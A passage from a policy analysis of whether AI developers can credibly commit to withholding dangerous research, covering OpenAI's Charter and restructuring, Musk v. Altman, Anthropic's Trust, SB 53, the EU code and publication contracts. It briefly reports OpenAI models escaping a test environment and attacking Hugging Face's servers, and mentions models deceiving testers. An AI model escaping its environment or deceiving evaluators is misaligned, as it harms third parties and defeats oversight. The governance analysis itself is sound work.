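Suppose that stopping late does three times as much harm as stopping early by the same distance. A developer that stops 2 points late now loses 12, while one that stops 2 points early still loses 4. If every best point in the range is equally likely, the best fixed rule moves to about 1.4 points below the average and loses about 14.5. Discretion then beats the rule only if the developer stops less than 2.2 points late or less than 3.8 points early, compared with the earlier limit of 3. Karnofsky's primer allows for a similar buffer, which triggers safeguards when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near.

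However, publishing a method later doesn't make up for the time defenders went without it. Altman wants developers to use new models rapidly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. If a company withholds a method of finding software flaws, most defenders must do without it even if an attacker also finds it. This was one worry about the cryptography findings.

Delaying publication also affects safety researchers outside the company. Suppose a company works out why one of its models deceived its testers but does not publish the explanation. Nobody else can check the explanation or look for the same fault in other models, and another developer may train its next system with that fault. When the paper does appear, the model it describes may no longer be in use.

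The case for withholding when in doubt also assumes that somebody will eventually publish the withheld work. OpenAI did so with GPT-2 but not with GPT-3. A developer seldom has much reason to revisit a decision to withhold, and it has a reason not to if the result is commercially useful. Secrecy under a default rule should therefore expire on a set date unless an outside body agrees to extend it.

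That date should depend on what the developer is withholding. It may need to withhold model weights for a long time, but a few weeks may be enough for a software flaw. If a safety finding would be of little use to an attacker, the developer should publish it by default and have to justify any delay.

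## Charters, boards and trusts inside the company

Requiring another body's consent does little to restrain a developer that can abolish that body for refusing. Some AI companies have tried to solve this problem by building the restraint into their own legal structure through charters, boards and trusts. Judging these arrangements requires knowing who can invoke them, whether they cover publication or only the release of models, who can change them, and whether anyone has used them.

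### The Charter after the restructuring

OpenAI's Charter once had a fairly strong legal position. From 2019, the non-profit controlled a commercial subsidiary whose operating agreement put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the agreement.

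In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the subsidiary with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the non-profit, agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. One of these concerned the Charter, and the two states worded it differently. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company undertakes only to "publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". (PBC stands for public benefit corporation.)

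A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI did not write the Charter's most demanding promise into the company's certificate of incorporation, which was necessary to bind the company legally.

Suppose OpenAI published a training method that helped people build dangerous models. California's attorney general could sue the company in San Francisco, whose courts have jurisdiction over disputes about the memorandum. But the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had departed from the Charter's principles, and the publication clause is only a forecast. The restructuring terms therefore add very little to the clause, even under the generous Delaware wording.

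It is also unclear who can change the Charter, which has no amendment procedure. California's memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address, without a date, so if OpenAI edited the page, it could argue that it had promised to publish whatever the page contained. The attorney general would presumably reply that OpenAI had promised to publish the text as it stood in October 2025, and no court has ruled on the question.

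The principles that Altman published in April 2026 make the Charter's position odder. He introduced them as "the principles that guide our work", which is close to the Charter's description of itself, but he mentioned neither the Charter nor the publication of research. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that September. As far as California is concerned, a blog post can't have replaced it, because ending the memorandum requires both parties' written consent. In practice, though, staff now have two statements of what the company stands for, and the newer one emphasizes adaptability and gives no guidance on when to stop publishing.

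### Stop and assist

The Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise is a useful comparison because keeping it would require OpenAI to give up the race when winning was worth most, which is when the earlier model predicts that an unenforced promise will fail.

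Unlike the Charter's publication clause, the promise to stand aside has a suggested trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the Charter does not name anyone to decide whether the other project shares OpenAI's values, whether it is careful enough and how close it is.

In August 2026 Altman told Time that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year (Not For Private Gain, 2026). If AGI was that near, any rival about as advanced as OpenAI seems to have had a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. But the clause applies only if a rival gets close first, and a company that expects to win will never think a rival has. Two laboratories with identical clauses could therefore both keep competing until AGI is built, each sincerely believing it is ahead.

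There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause or prepared to. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it still stands by the clause and to explain how it would work. The closest passage in Altman's principles is about working with governments before proceeding. It also mentions "other AGI efforts", but working with them is a much weaker commitment than standing aside for one of them.

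So adding a trigger would not by itself fix the publication clause. The stop-and-assist commitment has a trigger, but outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI would recognise that it had been met.

### What Musk v. Altman decided

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the first serious attempt to get a court to enforce what OpenAI's founders had said about openness. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, and argued that he did so on the condition that it would be open source and remain a non-profit.

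In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* explains that a gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can, and the donor may then sue to enforce it. She found a genuine dispute over whether Musk had attached his two conditions. When she earlier refused to block the restructuring, she wrote that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

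The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours and answered only the first question on the verdict form, finding that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding. Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

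Time limits on lawsuits matter to anyone who relies on a promise about a later stage. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw, and both periods ran from when he knew or should have known what was happening. He filed in August 2024 and testified that he had realised the truth only in 2022. But OpenAI had become commercial gradually. It announced a profit-making arm in 2019, and in September 2020 Musk publicly complained that its exclusive licence of GPT-3 to Microsoft seemed "the opposite of open".

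When a developer breaks a promise gradually, people relying on the promise have little to complain about if they sue at the first small departure, but they may be too late if they wait for a serious one.

Musk also accused the founders of fraud, and the January order shows why that claim is a poor fit for time inconsistency. In California a promise can be fraudulent if its maker never intended to keep it. The judge thought that Greg Brockman's private notes from November 2017 might support such a claim. Brockman had been assuring Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, and wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) But a founder who meant the promise and changed course years later, when the money became irresistible, would not have committed fraud, and that is the case Kydland and Prescott described.

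Musk sued to hold OpenAI to a promise to stay open. Had he won, the judgment could have made it harder for OpenAI to withhold its research for safety reasons. But a donor could use the same legal reasoning to restrict publication, by making a grant on the written condition that the recipient withhold a certain kind of dangerous research. On the judge's view of the law, the donor could sue if the recipient broke that condition. Open Philanthropy could have tried this in 2017, when it instead took comfort from a sentence on OpenAI's mission page. The method works only on charities that need donations, and the leading developers no longer need them.

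### A committee that can halt releases

After the restructuring, OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept more power over the company than its 26 per cent stake would suggest. A special class of shares gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The other shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted against a removal, the other shareholders would need about nine in ten of the remaining votes.

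On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

Nobody wrote these powers with research papers in mind. The California Attorney General's memorandum describes the committee's remit as safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Publishing a model's weights is plainly a release, so the committee could stop a successor to gpt-oss. Its power to stop a paper on how to train a model, or a proof that breaks a cipher, is much less clear. The directors' duty to consider only the mission is wider and would probably apply to a dangerous paper, but very few papers come before a board. The terms also don't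 mention ordering the company to publish, so the committee has no obvious remedy if managers suppress an embarrassing safety finding.

The committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions the committee asked for more information before its final review, which delayed the model. Kolter added that the committee had met no pushback.

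This is better evidence than most companies can offer, though it leaves out which models were delayed, for how long, and what the company lost by waiting. Kolter spoke of requests, although the committee has the authority to give orders. Perhaps it has never needed to use it. Compliance alone doesn't show that a company respects its committee, because a company would also comply if asked only for an extra week it could easily spare.

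A committee also has to know that there is something to stop. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Not For Private Gain gives the timeline. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and on 7 July OpenAI patched it and resumed testing. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but it is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

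A committee can insist on seeing a model before its launch because a launch is a large event with a set date. Staff can put a paper online on any day, so a body meant to control publication would depend even more on what they chose to send it.

### What the critics want fixed

The most common complaint about the committee's independence is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. A scholar of non-profit accountability, writing in Claims Journal, found it hard to see how these people could oversee themselves. The restructuring terms gave OpenAI a year to name one more director who would serve only the Foundation. Ten months in, it had appointed two new directors and put each on both boards.

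According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Some run companies that are large customers.

The critics could find no Foundation staff working on oversight, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. The committee's members are part-time. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is nearly the opposite of what the attorneys general negotiated, but he was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe who is in charge.

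OpenAI has not publicly defined the phrase "safety and security". The committee's authority rests partly on a September 2024 board resolution and partly on a contract between the Foundation and the company, neither of which is public. Without these documents, outsiders can't tell whether a dangerous paper falls within the committee's powers, or even whether OpenAI thinks it does.

The Foundation's wealth could also subtly bias the committee's decisions. Its stake was worth nearly $200 billion in 2026. If the committee blocked an important release and the company's value fell by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned to spend on its charitable work over the following year. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The committee's members must ignore these interests when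 they judge a risk, but a director who wants to use the Foundation's money to cure diseases has an unselfish reason to hope that the model is safe.

The terms protect some parts of this structure better than others.

| What OpenAI might want to change | What California's memorandum requires |
|---|---|
| The company's mission | The Foundation's written approval, after 21 days' notice to the attorney general |
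| The Foundation's right to appoint directors | The same |
| The committee's authority | Advance notice to the attorney general of any material change, with no fixed period |
| The Charter | Nothing specific |
| The memorandum itself | Written consent of the Foundation and the attorney general |

In the first two rows, the Foundation is a real obstacle only if its directors act differently in that role than they do on the company's board. Notice gives the attorney general time to object, hire experts at the Foundation's expense or go to court, but no veto. The Charter, which contains the only sentence about publishing less, is the least protected item in the table.

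### November 2023

In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its legal power to remove Altman as chief executive. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he had the job back within five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. The episode set off the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

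The board could dismiss a chief executive, but it could not make employees work for a successor. Everyone involved knew that a company whose value lies largely in its staff can lose most of that value in a weekend.

A board's formal power over publication is more likely to survive a dispute than its power over the chief executive was. Withholding a paper may infuriate its authors, but several hundred colleagues are unlikely to resign over it, and investors would often be pleased. The board's power would be at greater risk if it stopped the company's main product just before the company needed to raise money. Kolter's two delays went smoothly, but nobody has suggested that they were decisions of that size.

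### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic gave the power to choose board members to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic, the trustees hold a special class of stock created for this purpose and also advise the company's leaders. One appointee is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. His background is relevant because economists developed much of the theory of broken promises by studying central banks.

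The trustees have no power over individual papers or models. If they thought Anthropic was about to publish something dangerous, they could advise against it and choose different directors later, but by then it would already be public. The threat of replacement may make directors more careful, but only if they expect the trustees to notice and care. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Trust comes across as a body for good governance, not for AI safety in particular.

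The Trust has used its power to choose directors, but there is no public case of it using that power to enforce a safety promise. It was in place when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. The trustees may have agreed with the change, as some of the company's outside critics partly did. That would be a reasonable judgement, but it means the Trust doesn't guarantee any particular promise.

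Shareholders also have some power over the Trust. Anthropic's original design included what it called failsafe provisions, which allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this by saying the arrangement was experimental. A company trying out a new kind of institution does need some way to correct it, but any power to correct the institution can also be used to escape its constraints.

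### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its filing set up five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters through a single special share, while the Trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

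New shareholders therefore can't vote to make Anthropic publish something or stop publishing. They include Google and Broadcom, suppliers that bought about $10 billion and $1 billion of stock, respectively, at the time of the listing, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The structure protects reasonably well against investors who might want the founders to change their minds. It protects much less against the founders changing their own minds, which is the difficulty with a promise to restrict publication later.

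The employees' position recalls Schelling's house buyer, whose bet is worthless as a commitment if the other party to it can be bought off. Anthropic's staff own shares, which now have a public price. If the trustees blocked something profitable, staff could help vote to override them and would gain from doing so. Many joined because they worried about AI, so they might well side with the trustees, but the arrangement relies on that worry lasting.

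The company will also face other financial pressures. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. The $131 billion it held before the sale and the $117 billion it expected to keep from it would cover less than a third of that, so the rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. For now, the need for money is a reason for secrecy, but it could become a reason to publish, as it did for OpenAI with gpt-oss.

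Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, and listing has made its public purpose slightly easier to enforce. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over whether directors have balanced profit against that purpose. In a private company they need 2 per cent of the shares, but in a listed one $2 million worth is enough. At the closing price on 20 November that was about 22,500 shares, which a small group of worried investors could buy. They would then have to show that the directors had failed to strike a balance, and judges give directors wide discretion over what counts as a balance. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly describes the filing as giving the company wiggle room.

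OpenAI may soon face the same questions, since it reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or earlier. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the committee's contractual powers would remain in force after it does.

### A clause written for publication

OpenAI has already accepted binding terms about what it may publish, but to benefit Microsoft rather than the public. In 2019 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of its models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. Under the companies' 2025 deal, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's research, defined as "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" (Fortune, 2025), until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI has arrived. These deals show that a contract can specify what a developer must not release, for how long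 and to whom it answers, when a customer is paying for the restriction.

A clause restricting publication of dangerous work would need the same precision. It should name methods, code and weights separately, because a committee might want to withhold the code but publish a description of the method. It also has to cover results that aren't tied to a particular model, such as weaknesses in encryption.

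Whoever decides whether a paper is published must see it before release and must not own shares in the company. Getting the papers should be easy, since DeepMind already reviews its own for commercial secrets and other companies could send drafts to a safety committee at the same stage. Reading them is harder. Suppose a laboratory produces 300 papers a year and its staff flag one in twenty as possibly dangerous. The committee would then have 15 to judge, a little over one a month. A few part-time directors could manage that only with expert help. Someone independent would also have to check a sample of the other 285.

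The clause restricting publication should be in the certificate of incorporation, next to the mission, rather than in a charter on a website. Changing it should require the consent of someone who gains nothing from the change. Notice of 21 days does not give an outsider enough time to understand a technical dispute or to win it.

People outside the company also need to find out about a breach while they can still act on it. A public log could record each decision to publish or withhold flagged work, with the reason and a review date, but without the dangerous details. Such a log would have helped someone in Musk's position know when the time limit for acting on a breach had started. It would also expose a company that cited danger as a pretext for withholding work that was merely valuable, a practice that present structures do nothing to prevent.

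Leading developers would give up little by accepting such a clause today, because it would mostly forbid things they won't want to do until the market changes. The clause would become useful at that point, but the company would then have strong reason to regret signing it.

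## Laws, contracts and agreements that bind from outside

A company that regrets a promise needs a release from whoever can enforce it. If only its own directors and shareholders can do so, that release is easy to get. Outsiders with some power to penalize the company for breaking the promise may be harder to persuade.

The best-known public pledges in AI gave outsiders no power to enforce them. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had signed by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report what the models could do, and protect unreleased weights. There was no penalty for breaking these promises, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

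Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

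The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, Anthropic got 80, and Apple, the last to sign, got 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that doesn't fit the company scores it reports.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also have scored zero. But people relying on a promise can also see only what the company publishes. The study can't show what companies would have done without the pledges.

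xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides a clearer case of a broken promise. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. xAI found a way around the rule even though it had an exact, public, measurable trigger, which OpenAI's Charter lacks. Gallagher describes this and several similar cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

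Companies did not promise to withhold research in any of the eight White House commitments. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a progress report on the promises the company made at two later international summits, doesn't mention withholding research either.

### California's penalty for breaking your own rules

California has given some of these promises legal force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

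In the earlier model, a penalty had to be at least as large as the developer's gain from publishing. A $1 million fine will rarely match that gain for a company like OpenAI, which Gallagher reports was valued at $730 billion.

A developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently weaken a rule and do what the old rule prohibited before explaining the change. The publication requirement still improves on a purely voluntary policy, because the developer has to give its reasons in public.

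Enforcement depends on someone noticing a breach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves detection to journalists, whistleblowers and an attorney general who suspects a breach. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A researcher outside those roles who saw that a dangerous paper was about to be published would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

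The first public test of California's AI safety law came in September 2026, when a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it at least three times that year. OpenAI's framework describes sorting models into risk tiers in four categories, including loss of human control, but the company had published no tiers for its major releases since adopting the framework in May. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

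OpenAI has some basis for a defense, since it promised in its framework to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and had assessed the same models under its other set of rules. But SB 53 separately requires a developer to summarize the risk assessments it makes under its framework, and the other rules have no category for loss of control.

California sued OpenAI in November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the Attorney General's office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also objected to deceptive safety claims. Laws against public nuisance and deception are much older than SB 53, and a state can use them against a company whether or not the company has a framework. They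 may be a greater threat to developers than SB 53, but a suit over past conduct gives a developer little advance guidance on which papers it must withhold.

### Two frameworks at OpenAI

A law that penalises a company for breaking its own rules gives the company a reason to write weaker ones, and critics think OpenAI did this. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 it published a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain lists promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework or are stronger there.

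| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No general duty to stop development, but OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold | The internal safety group is responsible | A "holistic judgment", with no group named as responsible |
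| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Covered only "in some cases" |

The newer document is weaker only in some ways. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, for instance, while the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. There is a reasonable case for keeping a legal minimum separate from a more ambitious policy that the company can revise as it learns, because companies would experiment less with voluntary policies if every experiment brought legal risk.

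But outsiders who want a penalty behind the promise get only the minimum. The same thing happened at Anthropic, which published its own compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic wrote then that SB 53 ensured that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it dropped its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary document. (It did so openly, so "quietly" was accurate.)

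It is a little puzzling that companies took this trouble to avoid a $1 million fine. Perhaps they worried more about an official finding that they had broken the law, which could hurt them with customers or in other lawsuits. If so, legal duties may influence companies more than the fine alone would. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it might still be liable.

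*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A company can have a selfish reason to ask for this, since a law also binds its competitors. The request is no less useful for that, because in the two-firm model each firm had a reason to withhold only if it expected the other to do the same.

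SB 53 covers the publication of weights, because "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify. A developer that released weights would have to publish a report on the risks, but the law would prohibit the release only if the developer's own framework did. SB 53 doesn't restrict research papers. If a developer added a rule about dangerous papers to its framework, breaking that rule would probably violate the law. OpenAI's compliance framework contains no such rule.

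One part of SB 53 is even slightly counterproductive. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if anyone can already get much the same thing elsewhere. If a developer's model can explain a new way to make a weapon, that is a catastrophic risk under the law while the method is secret, but it may stop being one after somebody publishes the method in a paper.

### The European code

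The EU's AI Act sets duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

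The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". Signatories write their own criteria, but these must include measurable levels of risk and a safety margin, and the regulator sees the unredacted framework. SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets from what it publishes if it explains the type of redaction and keeps the original for five years.

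The code's examples of safety measures include initially withholding a model's weights. The code doesn't ban open weights, so whether a developer can release them depends largely on the assessment before release.

The code has its own version of the careless-rival clause, which exempts a developer from the security requirements for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it also means that one company's decision to publish weights can reduce the security that other companies must provide for their less capable models.

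Signatories to the code must tell the EU's AI Office about developments, including new research methods, that materially change the risks. The code's examples include new architectures that make models much more capable and training techniques that make it easier to train a model across many sites. A developer might promise to withhold methods like these. The code therefore lets a regulator learn about a dangerous method without anybody publishing it. However, the code's measures on risk assessment and reporting do not give the regulator power to stop the developer from publishing the method later.

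### What a government can keep secret

The United States has some older powers over dangerous information, which lawmakers designed mainly for weapons and military secrets.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can show a patent application to defence agencies. If one of them concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and the government can keep renewing it. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. One who obeys can ask the government for compensation. About 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s.

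The NSA has used secrecy orders against academic cryptography. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a cipher device in October 1977 and received a secrecy order in 1978. His university and the press protested, and the government lifted the order within months.

The patent office could act on Davida's work because he had applied for a patent. If someone posts a method online without applying, the office has nothing to act on before publication, and American law lets an inventor publish first and apply up to a year later. Pure mathematics isn't patentable, so a weakness in a cipher might never come before the office.

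Export controls are broader in one respect, because telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. That matters to AI laboratories, which hire from all over the world. But the Commerce Department's rules mostly exclude information that is already public and research intended for publication.

The department has applied these rules to AI a few times. In 2020 it restricted a narrow type of software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule exempted published weights, so a company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to customers in many countries, but not to publish them.

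That exemption was a policy choice. The department already makes an exception to it for computer files that let a machine produce a gun, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online. It could try to write a similar exception for dangerous model weights.

A developer would probably challenge a legal limit on publication as a restriction on free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued over rules that required a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. A panel of federal appeal judges ruled for him in 1999. The court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it did. A different appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, while leaving room for regulation. It is harder to argue that model weights are speech, because no person can read them. A paper that explains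 a training method is much closer to ordinary speech, and American courts are very reluctant to let the government ban speech before publication.

Under the 2009 executive order that governs classification, the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's privately funded research falls outside the system. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act treats as secret no matter who develops it. In 1979 the government used that law to win a temporary order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

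There is no well-known case of the government using any of these powers to stop a company from publishing an AI training method, though secrecy orders are hard to observe. In their joint statement on the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI described consulting the government and didn't mention an order. Congress could create an AI version of the nuclear rule, but officials would need to decide which training improvements were dangerous, and these are much harder to separate from ordinary computer science than a bomb design is.

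### Signing before the outcome is known

A developer can agree by contract to a restriction that the government would struggle to impose by law. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to let the agency review anything he wrote about it, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without asking. In 1980 the US Supreme Court gave the government everything he had earned from the book because he had broken the agreement, although the government did not argue in the case that the book contained classified information.

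*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives a good explanation of why a profitable company would sign a binding commitment, though it concerns a different promise. It proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's annual output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent of output, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

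Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company earns 2 per cent of it, or $2 trillion, in a year. Under this schedule it would owe $209 billion for that year. But if the company now sees only a 1 per cent chance of earning that much in 15 years' time, and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, the promise costs it about $500 million today. It may get that back in goodwill from staff, customers and governments. Once the company knows it is about to earn $2 trillion, goodwill would not be enough to persuade it to sign.

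Like the Windfall Clause, a promise to restrict publication should be easy to make now, because most developers don't expect ever to want to publish something dangerous. But a company pays under the Windfall Clause when it is extremely rich, whereas it would be most tempted to publish a dangerous method or model when it was falling behind, needed customers and had little lead left to protect. By then it might not be able to pay a fine, so it should hand over the money when it makes the promise.

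### A deposit against publication

Suppose a developer puts money in an account it doesn't control. If it publishes dangerous work after reaching an agreed trigger, it loses the deposit. In the earlier model, the developer gained 3 by publishing, so a deposit of 3 is enough if everyone knows the developer will lose it.

A developer that publishes despite its promise might still keep its deposit by arguing that its system had not reached the capability level that triggers the restriction. If it thinks it has an even chance of winning that argument, a deposit of 6 deters it only as much as the certain loss of 3 would.

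The difference can decide whether the developer signs. In the same model, the developer gained 2 by being able to make a promise that others believed. Suppose that tying up money costs it 5 per cent a year more than the deposit earns. Over ten years, a deposit of 3 costs 1.5 and is worth making, but a deposit of 6 costs 3, which is more than the developer gains. So a vague trigger weakens the contract and can also make it too expensive for a developer that sincerely wants to be bound.

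The developer could instead deposit its own shares, which would be cheaper to tie up. Their value would rise with the company's, so the penalty would grow as the stakes did. But the shares would be worth least if the company was failing, which is when it might be most tempted to publish, so including some cash would be safer.

American courts also refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss. This rule is less of an obstacle here because courts are more willing to accept a sum fixed in advance when the loss is hard to measure. The harm from a dangerous publication could be enormous and would be hard to prove afterwards. The contract would still need to explain how the parties chose the figure.

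A contract to restrict publication binds a developer only if someone can sue to enforce it. Two parties to a contract can normally agree to cancel it, so a developer could easily escape a deal with a friendly investor. The contract should therefore name an outside beneficiary who has the right to enforce it and must consent to any change.

Giving the deposit to the organisation that can sue would be a mistake. A charity that stood to receive $1 billion if the developer broke its promise might not try very hard to prevent a breach, and it might accept half the money to keep quiet. The deposit could instead fund defences against whatever the developer published, and two or three independent organisations could have the right to sue, so the developer would have to win over all of them to avoid a lawsuit.

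A lawsuit after publication can only transfer money. To prevent harm, the contract would have to require the developer to show flagged work to an outside reviewer before publication, perhaps 30 days ahead. If the reviewer objected, the work would stay private until an arbitrator decided, and a beneficiary of the contract could ask a court to enforce the delay. Courts are much more willing to enforce secrecy that a company agreed to than secrecy that a government imposes.

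No leading developer is known to have signed a contract like this. The burden of a clear version seems light enough that a refusal would be informative, at least from a company that had asked the public to trust its promise.

### Agreements between developers

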